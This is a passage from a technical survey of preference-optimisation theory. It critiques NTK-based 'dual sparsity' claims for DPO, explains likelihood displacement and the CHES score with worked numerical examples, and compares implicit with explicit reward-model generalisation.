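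Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of the triangle-curl to future work. Ordinary preference datasets are poorly suited to measuring it because they rarely contain repeated judgements of all three pairs among the same three responses. If preferences are near 70% and each pair has 100 votes, the estimated curl of one triple has a standard error of 0.38. Detecting a curl of 0.19 would take about 1,600 votes on each pair.

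## Networks linearised around the reference model

A transformer's features change during training, unlike those of a log-linear policy. But if fine-tuning barely moves the weights, the features may stay nearly constant. The network then behaves like a linear model over those features, and theorems about logistic regression apply to it. Sasaki and Sato use this approximation to study which preference pairs and weights determine the result of DPO training.

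### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a number that a network computes from an input x, and let θ₀ be its weights before fine-tuning. Near θ₀, the first-order Taylor approximation is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This approximation is linear in the weights, although f can still depend on x in a complicated way. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is the feature vector, with one entry per weight.

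For example, suppose the output is the product ab of two weights, both starting at 1. The gradient is then (1, 1), and the linear approximation is 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1). If both weights rise to 1.1, it gives 1.20, close to the true value of 1.21. If both rise to 3, it gives 5, but the true value is 9.

A gradient descent step on a training input x′ changes the output on x by about

−η · ℓ′ · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

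Here η is the learning rate and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x′. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K, measures how much training on one input affects the output on another.

The theory began with randomly initialised networks, for which K stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended it to pretrained models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. In their definition, fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the linear approximation predicts the change in output and the gradients stay close to their starting values.

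### DPO in the linear regime

For DPO, the relevant output is the implicit reward gap of a pair, which is zero when training starts at the reference policy. With Δθ = θ − θ₀, the gap of pair i is approximately Φᵢ · Δθ, where

Φᵢ = β · ( ∇log π_θ₀(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ₀(y_l | x) ).

The loss on the pair becomes −log σ(Φᵢ · Δθ), which is the logistic regression loss with fixed features, as it is for log-linear policies. Gopalan and colleagues used the same expansion for large β.

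Sasaki and Sato propose dual sparsity to explain earlier findings that alignment training leaves most weights almost unchanged. Under dual sparsity, only a few preference pairs determine the update, and each pair affects only a few weights.

They first assume separability, meaning that some Δθ gives every pair a positive gap. This is plausible when the model has 124 million weights and is trained on 1,000 pairs. It would fail if the data contained the same pair with opposite labels, because the two features would be exact opposites.

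If training proceeds in very small steps, the update after time T is a weighted sum of the features:

Δθ(T) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(T) · Φᵢ, where Aᵢ(T) is the integral of σ(−gapᵢ) over the training time.

Here σ(−gapᵢ) is the pair's usual weight in the DPO gradient.

### The maximum-margin direction

As with log-linear policies, the weights grow without limit when the pairs are separable. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that their direction still converges to the maximum-margin direction u, the unit vector that maximises the smallest value of u · Φᵢ.

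This happens because σ(−gap) is close to e^(−gap) for large gaps, so the pairs with the smallest gaps eventually dominate the gradient. A pair with a gap of 5 has about 147 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 10. In the limit, u is a weighted sum of the features of only the support pairs, which all have the smallest gap along u. Sasaki and Sato's Lemma 1 applies this theorem to linearised DPO.

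Suppose there are two pairs, with features (1, 0) and (2, 1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), and only the first pair is a support pair. Solving the training equations numerically gives:

| Training time | Loss on the first pair | Angle from the maximum-margin direction | Second pair's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.69 | 18° | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6° | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3° | 6% |
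| 100,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 1.5° | 3% |

Soudry and colleagues prove that this slowness is general. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t.

### How many pairs determine the update

Lemma 2 of Sasaki and Sato is meant to show that there are few support pairs. It states that their number is at most λ_max/γ², where γ is the smallest gap along u and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Φᵢ · Φⱼ.

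To prove this, take s support pairs. Each has a gap of exactly γ along u, so the sum of their features has length at least sγ. That length is also at most √(s · λ_max). Squaring and dividing by s gives sγ² ≤ λ_max.

The lemma is true but implies nothing about sparsity. All n pairs have a gap of at least γ along u, so applying the same proof to all of them gives nγ² ≤ λ_max. The bound is therefore never smaller than n. In the example with two pairs, it is 5.8.

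This also casts doubt on the paper's numerical check. For 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato report values of 14.58 for GPT-2 Small and 11.33 for GPT-2 Medium, and conclude that there are at most 14 and 11 support pairs. By the paper's definitions, both values should be at least 100. One possible cause is that they measured the gaps on the trained network instead of computing them from the features.

The number of support pairs can be very large when there are many more features than examples. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives conditions under which every example is almost certain to be a support vector. For n examples whose features vary equally in all directions, this takes on the order of n log n dimensions. For 100 pairs, n log n is about 460, far below the 124 million weights of GPT-2 Small. Gradients of real networks vary far more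 in some directions than in others, so the result does not establish that every pair is a support pair in DPO, but it makes sparsity a poor default assumption.

Sasaki and Sato also measured Aᵢ directly on 1,000 pairs. The following table gives the share of the total held by the top 10% of pairs. An even distribution would give them 10%.

| Model | After 1 epoch | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
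| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (100 epochs) | 39.6% (1,000 epochs) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (100 epochs) | 43.7% (1,000 epochs) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (2 epochs) | 52.5% (3 epochs) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (2 epochs) | 43.8% (3 epochs) |

The weights clearly become concentrated, but there can still be many support pairs. Suppose all the features are at right angles to one another, and 10% of the pairs have features with one sixth the squared length of the rest. Every pair is then a support pair, but those 10% get 40% of the weight, because a pair with a short gradient needs more weight to reach the same gap.

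After one epoch, a common length for DPO training, the weights are almost equal. The linear model then predicts an update close to the unweighted average of all the features, with no sparsity across pairs.

### Whether each pair affects few weights

The other half of dual sparsity is that Φᵢ has few non-zero entries. Sasaki and Sato assume this because the preferred and rejected responses share tokens, whose gradients cancel in the subtraction. They acknowledge that they have not derived it from the architecture, and that it may fail when the two responses have nothing in common.

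The cancellation is exact only for the opening that the two responses share. After the first difference, even a word that appears in both responses follows different text, so its gradients differ. Cancellation shortens the feature but doesn't necessarily make it sparse, because the gradient for a single remaining token can involve weights in every layer.

They tested the assumption on five models, comparing a representative DPO feature with the corresponding gradient for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ∇log π(y_w | x):

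| Model | Near-zero entries, DPO | Near-zero entries, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 91.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 94.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 92.1% | 13.6% |

The contrast is striking, but the DPO feature contains a factor of β and the SFT feature does not. The paper reports neither β nor the threshold for "near zero". If β was 0.1, the threshold was the same for both methods and the entries were normally distributed, multiplying by β would alone raise the near-zero share for Llama from 16% to 96%, more than the whole observed difference. For GPT-2 Medium it would raise the share from 4% to 41%, so cancellation or something else would have to explain the rest.

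The main theorem combines the two kinds of sparsity. If there are s support pairs and each feature has at most k non-zero entries, the update direction has at most s · k of them. Even with the reported figures, this bound allows a dense update, because for GPT-2 Small, 14 support pairs times 8.7% of the weights is more than 100%.

The choice of optimiser weakens the argument further. Developers normally train with a version of Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight. Malladi and colleagues approximate its early steps by the sign of the gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam has a different limit, which maximises the smallest gap relative to the largest change in any single weight. This limit favours spreading the update over many weights rather than making large changes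 to a few. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), that result holds for full batches, but the limit can change when Adam processes one example at a time.

Sparse updates also occur without preference pairs. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports update sparsity of 46–80% in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One of its two SFT models reached 70%, so sparse updates require neither DPO's loss nor the subtraction of gradients.

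### Interference between tasks

If DPO updates are sparse, separately trained updates might be easier to combine. Sasaki and Sato tested this on GPT-2 with 100 pairs per task. They took the direction u from training on one task and computed its inner product with the average feature of another task. They also took the top 1% of entries in each task's average feature and measured what share of the entries in either set were in both.

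| Tasks and model | Interference, SFT | Interference, DPO | Overlap, SFT | Overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless, Small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 54.9% | 18.9% |
| Helpful and harmless, Medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 49.3% | 11.4% |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback, Small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback, Medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 60.5% | 17.7% |

Interference is 11 to 35 times lower under DPO. But the average DPO feature contains β again, and if β was 0.1, interference would be only 1.1 to 3.5 times lower without it. The overlap doesn't depend on scale and is 2.7 to 4.3 times lower under DPO, which is better evidence that the two tasks rely on different weights.

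The best evidence comes from adding the updates together in GPT-2 Medium. When the helpful and harmless updates were combined, performance on the helpful task fell from 0.631 to 0.521 under SFT and from 0.668 to 0.641 under DPO. DPO also lost less on the other three measurements. This supports the practical claim that DPO models merge well, though dual sparsity may not be the cause.

### Unlimited training and small changes

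The maximum-margin theorem describes what happens as Δθ grows without limit, while the linear approximation holds only while Δθ stays small. A network can satisfy both approximately if a tiny change in its weights produces large gaps. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that, in simple networks, training reaches any fixed target loss, even 10⁻¹⁰, within the linear regime if the starting weights are large enough, but eventually leaves that regime if it continues forever from fixed starting weights.

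*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that the change can be sudden. In its setting, the network first fits all the training data while behaving like a linear model. Training then moves it out of the region around its starting point and begins to maximise the margin of the full nonlinear network. Lemma 1 may therefore describe a limit that a real network never approaches.

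Training for three epochs can show that easy pairs lose influence, but the sigmoid in the DPO gradient guarantees this for any network, linear or not. It cannot show convergence to the maximum-margin direction, because the error shrinks only logarithmically with training time. The 1,000-epoch GPT-2 runs provide more evidence about the limit, but they are also more likely to leave the linear regime. In GPT-2 Medium, the average difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses grew from 11.7 after the first epoch to 128.6 after the last.

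### Whether fine-tuning stays linear

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A kernel method that used only the initial gradients came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. With 64 examples per class, the kernel method reached 89.2% on film-review sentiment, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning, but only 77.8% on classifying questions, compared with 93.2%. The criteria were lenient because a task could pass if the linearised model achieved half the improvement from fine-tuning.

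They also prove that wide networks show kernel behaviour when the pretrained model already nearly solves the task, so that the derivative of the loss vanishes as the width grows. DPO does not meet this condition, because it starts with a gradient weight of 0.5 on every pair, however wide or capable the network is.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank correction to each. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a sufficiently high rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, provided that full fine-tuning is already in the linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured how far LoRA departs from a linearised model, again with RoBERTa. They added a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting weights. On film-review sentiment,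 the results included:

| λ | Distance from the starting weights | KL divergence between the real and linearised models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

Without a penalty, the KL divergence is about as large as if the real model gave a class 90% probability and the linearised model gave it 41%. Having few trainable parameters therefore does not make training linear. Even the strongest penalty removed less than half of the divergence, and it reduced accuracy. The theoretical bound on the difference between the two models also grows with training time, so it does not justify taking training time to infinity.

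Larger models give more favourable results under reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* compares fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their linearised versions. The KL divergence between the two was 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by SFT. These figures seem to be averages per token. If so, even 0.05 adds up to 10 over a 200-token response, which matters because DPO's loss depends on the probabilities of whole responses.

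A change in the kernel matters less if only its scale changes, because that alters the speed of training but not its path. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its initial value. This is encouraging, although a few large eigenvalues can dominate the cosine similarity and hide changes in the rest of the kernel.

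Evidence on DPO itself is scarcer. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained a linearised version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the DPO loss and compared it with ordinary DPO. Each run used 6,000 pairs, one epoch and β = 0.01. Erdogan trained separate updates for helpfulness and verbosity, then added them in different proportions. Multiplying the verbosity update by up to 5 changed the linearised model's behaviour smoothly. With ordinary DPO, the same scaling sometimes caused abrupt changes in behaviour or a collapse in helpfulness. The update from one epoch of ordinary DPO therefore stopped acting linearly when it was made a few times larger, and longer training can enlarge it in the same way.

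## Freely moving hidden embeddings: why preferred responses can lose probability

The DPO loss can fall while a preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's log-probability falls even more. Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the preferred responses lower than it started. Other responses must then gain probability. The displacement is benign if these responses are about as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

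A linearised network can show the same behaviour, but its gradients depend on the whole backbone and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues use the unconstrained features model, whose gradients are simple enough to work out by hand.

### A separate vector for every text

The trainable parameters in this model are the unembedding matrix W and one free vector h for each possible text. The model keeps the transformer's softmax and product of next-token probabilities, so researchers can insert W and h from a real language model into the formulas.

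In a transformer, all texts share the backbone's weights. The model leaves out the backbone, so different texts affect each other only through W, and each hidden embedding can take any value.

### One step on a pair of tokens

Suppose both responses are single tokens, and hold W fixed for now. The two probabilities come from the same hidden embedding h and have the same normaliser, so

log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) = (W_w − W_l) · h.

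A gradient step on the DPO loss therefore moves h along the direction d = W_w − W_l. The score of every token v in the vocabulary changes in proportion to W_v · d. Its log-probability changes in proportion to

W_v · d − Σ_u π(u | x) · (W_u · d),

which is the change in its own score minus the average change. The preferred token loses probability whenever its score changes by less than the average.

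For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and training favours No over Never. The direction d is (1, 0) − (2, −1) = (−1, 1), and the average change in score is −0.95.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0.90 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Never | (2, −1) | 0.05 | −3 | −2.05 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 0.05 | +2 | +2.95 |

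The log-probability of No rises by 2 relative to Never, as it should under DPO, but No still becomes less likely. This happens because No and Never have similar unembeddings, and subtracting Never's from No's leaves a direction that points towards Yes.

Since W is fixed, d never changes, and it is easy to see what further training does. With β = 0.1:

| Multiple of d added to h | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
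|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.4% | 53% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.004% | 96% | 0.51 |

The loss falls throughout training, even though the model ends up answering "Yes". This could not happen if "No" and "Never" were the only tokens, because "No" would gain any probability that "Never" lost. The DPO loss does not constrain responses outside the data, and here the unembeddings determine which of those responses gain probability.

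With W fixed, this model is a log-linear policy whose features are the unembeddings and whose weights are h. Log-linear policies can therefore suffer displacement even though their loss is convex. Razin and colleagues state in an appendix that linear models do not suffer displacement, but they mean models in which h is fixed and W is trained. Each token then has its own weights, and the log-probability of the preferred token changes in proportion to (1 − π_w + π_l) · ‖h‖², which is never negative.

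In their main theorem, both W and h are trained, and the two effects add up. To produce the probabilities in the example, h must be about (5.8, 8.7), so training W at the same rate would add about 16 to the change for No and outweigh the −0.05. The example therefore works only if h moves much more readily than W. This is plausible in a transformer, where billions of backbone weights can move h, but the theorem does not establish it.

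### Single tokens in real models

Razin and colleagues tested OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After a short supervised phase, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The probability of the preferred token dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96, averaged over runs. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never, the probability of Yes rose by 0.40 in the first five steps.

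These figures are the largest falls between any two steps of a run, and some of the falls were temporary. In four of the six combinations of model and tokens, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than before DPO. In OLMo-1B, the probability that first went to Yes later moved to harmless variants of No with a leading space. The experiment shows that an opposite answer can gain probability during training, but not that training usually ends with this result.

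### Longer responses and the CHES score

Two longer responses share hidden embeddings up to the first token where they differ, and the analysis above applies to that token. After that token, each response has its own hidden embeddings, and moving those of the preferred response can only make that response more likely. The two responses still affect each other through W, because lowering a token's score at one position also lowers it at every position with a similar hidden embedding.

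The effect of W on the preferred response is a sum over pairs of positions. Each term is the inner product of two hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the predicted next-token probabilities. Across three models and two datasets, over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

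CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

S_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and S_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term measures how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. The second measures how much raising the probability of each token in the preferred response also raises that of its other tokens. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

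For single-token responses, both sums equal h, so the CHES score is always zero and cannot explain the No and Never example, which depends on the unembeddings.

The score also depends on response length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −7,500. A length-normalised version replaces the sums with averages and gives zero in both cases.

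To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of preferred responses fell most in the groups with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings predicted the falls. A comparison with the difference in length would have been useful, because high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses.

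### Safety training that reduced refusals

The most serious case came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself and labelled refusals as preferred. For over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred one. On the training prompts, DPO then lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

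Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high length-normalised CHES scores. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less, even with its strength tuned to maximise that rate.

The advantage of filtering may come partly from shorter training. The full training set had about 370 pairs, so the 5% kept by filtering is about 18 pairs, fewer than the batch size of 32. One pass over them is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full set. A random subset of the same size would have been a useful control. Another result supports the role of similarity more directly. When every pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer, taken from a human-labelled dataset, DPO caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

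### Supervised terms and DPO-Positive

A supervised term adds −λ log π_θ(y_w | x) to the loss on each pair. Razin and colleagues prove that this adds

λ · ‖∇ log π_θ(y_w | x)‖²

to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. The addition is never negative, but it is small when the response is already likely. In the No and Never example, with β = 0.1 and W fixed, λ must exceed 1 to stop No from falling at 90%. If No has already fallen to 79%, a λ of 0.15 is enough, and at 47% it takes only 0.05. A weak supervised term may therefore let the preferred response fall some way before stopping it.

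DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the preferred response's log ratio extra weight inside the sigmoid only when that response is less likely than under the reference policy. This also adds an upward push on the response's probability, which disappears once the probability returns to its reference level.

Training can damage a model even when preferred responses stay probable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a length-normalised version of DPO with a supervised term. Preferred responses mostly kept their probability, but the models got worse at tasks that the training did not target. The study did not test training without the supervised term, so it does not show how much displacement the term prevented.

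### Capacity, response length and supervised training

Razin and colleagues also used their single-token experiment to test earlier explanations:

- Tajwar and colleagues suggested limited model capacity and large datasets. A model of 8 billion parameters trained on one prompt should then be safe, but Llama-3-8B showed one of the largest drops.
- Tajwar and colleagues and Pal and colleagues pointed to responses of several tokens. Single-token responses should then be safe, and they are not.
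- *From r to Q* blamed the supervised phase before DPO. Models that skipped this phase still showed drops of 0.10 to 0.99.

These factors are unnecessary for displacement, but they can make it worse. When there are several prompts, updates to W from one prompt can affect another even if their labels do not conflict. Suppose the model is also trained to prefer Sure over Maybe on a second prompt. If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings and Sure is more likely than Maybe on the first prompt, this training lowers the probability of No on the first prompt.

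### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed that preferred responses lose probability because of the downward push on rejected ones. In a softmax model with fixed features, pushing down one token raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token gains most, and unlikely tokens usually lose probability. This effect, which they call the squeezing effect, is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

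In the No and Never example, the squeezing effect predicts a gain for No, which is the most likely token. The table compares the changes in log-probability, up to a positive factor for each row:

| What training changes | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| h only, both pushes | −0.05 | −2.05 | +2.95 |
| W only, downward push on Never | +0.14 | −1.72 | −0.72 |
| W only, both pushes | +0.15 | −1.85 | −0.85 |

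The squeezing effect alone therefore cannot explain why No loses probability. It is more likely to explain such a drop in longer responses, where the upward and downward pushes act on different texts and need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated there.

Their experiments support the prediction about where the probability goes. When they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO, preferred responses, rejected responses, paraphrases and unrelated sentences all became less likely. But the summed log-probability of the model's top choice at each position of the preferred response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

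To remedy this, Ren and Sutherland run supervised training on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard model, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

The squeezing effect should also be weaker when the model generates the rejected responses itself, because it then assigns them higher probability. But in the refusal experiment the model had generated both responses, and displacement was still severe. So an unlikely rejected response may worsen displacement but isn't necessary for it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which later analyzes the squeezing effect, also uses the unconstrained features model, so the two lines of work now start from similar assumptions.

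### A condition for any network

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, make no assumption about the architecture. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

The preferred response therefore loses probability when the rejected response's gradient, g_l, extends further in the direction of g_w than g_w itself does. In the No and Never example with W fixed, g_w is (0.05, 0) and g_l is (1.05, −1), which again gives −0.05. Because No is already likely, g_w is short, so g_l easily extends further in that direction.

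When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the preferred response became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, and the expression above changed sign as predicted. The condition is more general than the CHES score, but it requires the gradients of both responses, while CHES requires only their hidden embeddings.

Two of their other claims are too strong. They state that when the preferred response loses probability, that probability goes mainly to the most likely output. Suppose No shared its 90% with a slightly more likely synonym that had almost the same unembedding. Both would lose probability, and Yes would gain. They also state that the difference between the two responses' probabilities never shrinks, but in the No and Never example it shrinks from 85 percentage points to 47 once h has moved by d. A small step always increases the ratio of the probabilities,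 but not always the difference.

In one experiment on where the probability goes, a model was asked for 11 × 12 and trained to prefer five correct responses over five incorrect ones. The model's most likely response, which was in neither group, gained probability. The preferred responses also gained probability, so the experiment shows that probability can go to an unintended response, but it doesn't show displacement.

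### An explanation from the loss alone

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) analyze optimal policies rather than training dynamics. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalizes moving away from the reference policy only on responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every optimum of this objective gives the compared responses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their reference probability.

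This predicts that the preferred response loses probability in nearly all pairs, however different the two responses are. But Razin and colleagues found that preferred responses gained probability in pairs with low CHES scores. The DPO loss is compatible with both objectives, so the theorem identifies solutions that training might reach but doesn't prove that it does.

Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward with β · (log ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. When a preferred response loses probability, this reward drops much faster than DPO's. The theoretical limit rises from 37% to 100% of the reference probability, so preferred responses are no longer forced to lose probability, though they are not guaranteed to gain it. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four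 epochs, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

### Later evidence

Later studies confirm the problem beyond the 2024 experiments. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed causes and notes that several papers attribute displacement to similar responses but measure similarity in different ways.

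Other work emphasises the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to rejected responses that are already easy for the model to rule out, because they still produce large, noisy gradients. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that downward updates grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions. Neither explanation excludes an effect of similarity, since an update can depend on both the size of the downward push and the overlap between responses.

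The effect can also change during training. In *ACPO* (2026), another study of models that process images and text, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose early in DPO training and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. Because their implicit reward was still positive, the preferred responses remained more likely than under the reference policy. They had lost part of an earlier gain, which is milder than displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a reason for this pattern. On data unlike the training set, the upward push on preferred responses had more influence early in DPO training, and the downward push on rejected responses had more later.

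## The implicit reward compared with a separate reward model

Every reward is equivalent to the implicit reward of some tabular policy, so for unrestricted models it makes no difference whether developers train a separate reward model or use the policy's own log ratios. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the two approaches generalise equally well in real networks. In later experiments, they did not, even when both started from the same transformer.

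### The first comparison

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit and separate (or explicit) rewards trained on the same preference data, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward was more accurate in 52% of runs, roughly a tie. On five other datasets of conversations, summaries and answers, it was more accurate in over 90%. The differences were modest, with the implicit reward 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most.

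Small differences in accuracy can still affect training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then ran two more rounds on new responses, using either the implicit reward or a separate reward model to label them. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

### Where each reward reads the response

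To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared how the two rewards use the transformer. The explicit reward is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden embedding after the network has read the prompt and the whole response, and u is a trainable vector called a linear head. The implicit reward adds up the log ratios of the response's tokens, and the network computes each token's probability from the hidden embedding before that token.

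When the response is a single token, the implicit reward uses the same hidden embedding for every response to a given prompt, so only the rows of the unembedding matrix W distinguish the responses. The explicit reward uses a different hidden embedding for each response, and similar responses usually have similar embeddings.

### How one training step changes another response's reward

A small gradient step on the pair (y_w, y_l) changes the reward of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by approximately

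η · g · ∇r(x̄, ȳ) · ( ∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l) ).

Here η is the learning rate and g = σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)) is the pair's usual weight in the gradient. Razin and colleagues hold the backbone fixed, so the hidden embeddings do not change. They train only u for the explicit reward and W for the implicit one.

The gradient of the explicit reward with respect to u is just h(x, y), so the change is

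η · g · h(x̄, ȳ) · ( h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ).

The reward of ȳ rises if its hidden embedding is more aligned with the preferred response's embedding than with the rejected response's. The tokens affect the reward only through the embeddings.

For the implicit reward, consider a token v that follows a text with hidden embedding h. Let p be the vector of next-token probabilities there, and let e_v be the vector with a 1 for v and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to W is (e_v − p)hᵀ. The inner product of this gradient with that of a token v̄ in ȳ, which has its own h̄ and p̄, is ρ · (h̄ · h), where

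ρ = [1 if v̄ = v, otherwise 0] − p(v̄) − p̄(v) + p̄ · p.

Summing these products over all pairs of positions in ȳ and y_w, subtracting the same sum for ȳ and y_l, and multiplying the result by ηgβ² gives the change in the implicit reward.

The coefficient ρ makes the implicit reward depend on the specific tokens. It is positive when the two tokens are the same and can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

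For example, suppose a model learns to prefer Yes over No as an answer to one prompt, and two other answers, Certainly and Nope, do not appear in the data. The changes, up to a positive factor for each kind of reward, are:

| Response | Probability | Hidden embedding after the response | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | (1, 0) | +0.6 | +1.0 |
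| No | 0.2 | (0, 1) | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Certainly | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Nope | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The explicit reward model learns to score Certainly above Nope, but the implicit reward falls by the same amount for both. This is because the change for any token other than Yes and No is proportional to the probability of No minus the probability of Yes.

### The theorem on unseen tokens

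Razin and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem, under these conditions:

- The hidden embeddings are fixed, and the reference policy is the model at the start of training.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Both kinds of reward can rank every training pair correctly.
- The learning rate is below (2/B²) · min(1/β², 1), where B is the length of the longest hidden embedding in the training data.
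- The test responses are single tokens that never appear as responses in the training data.

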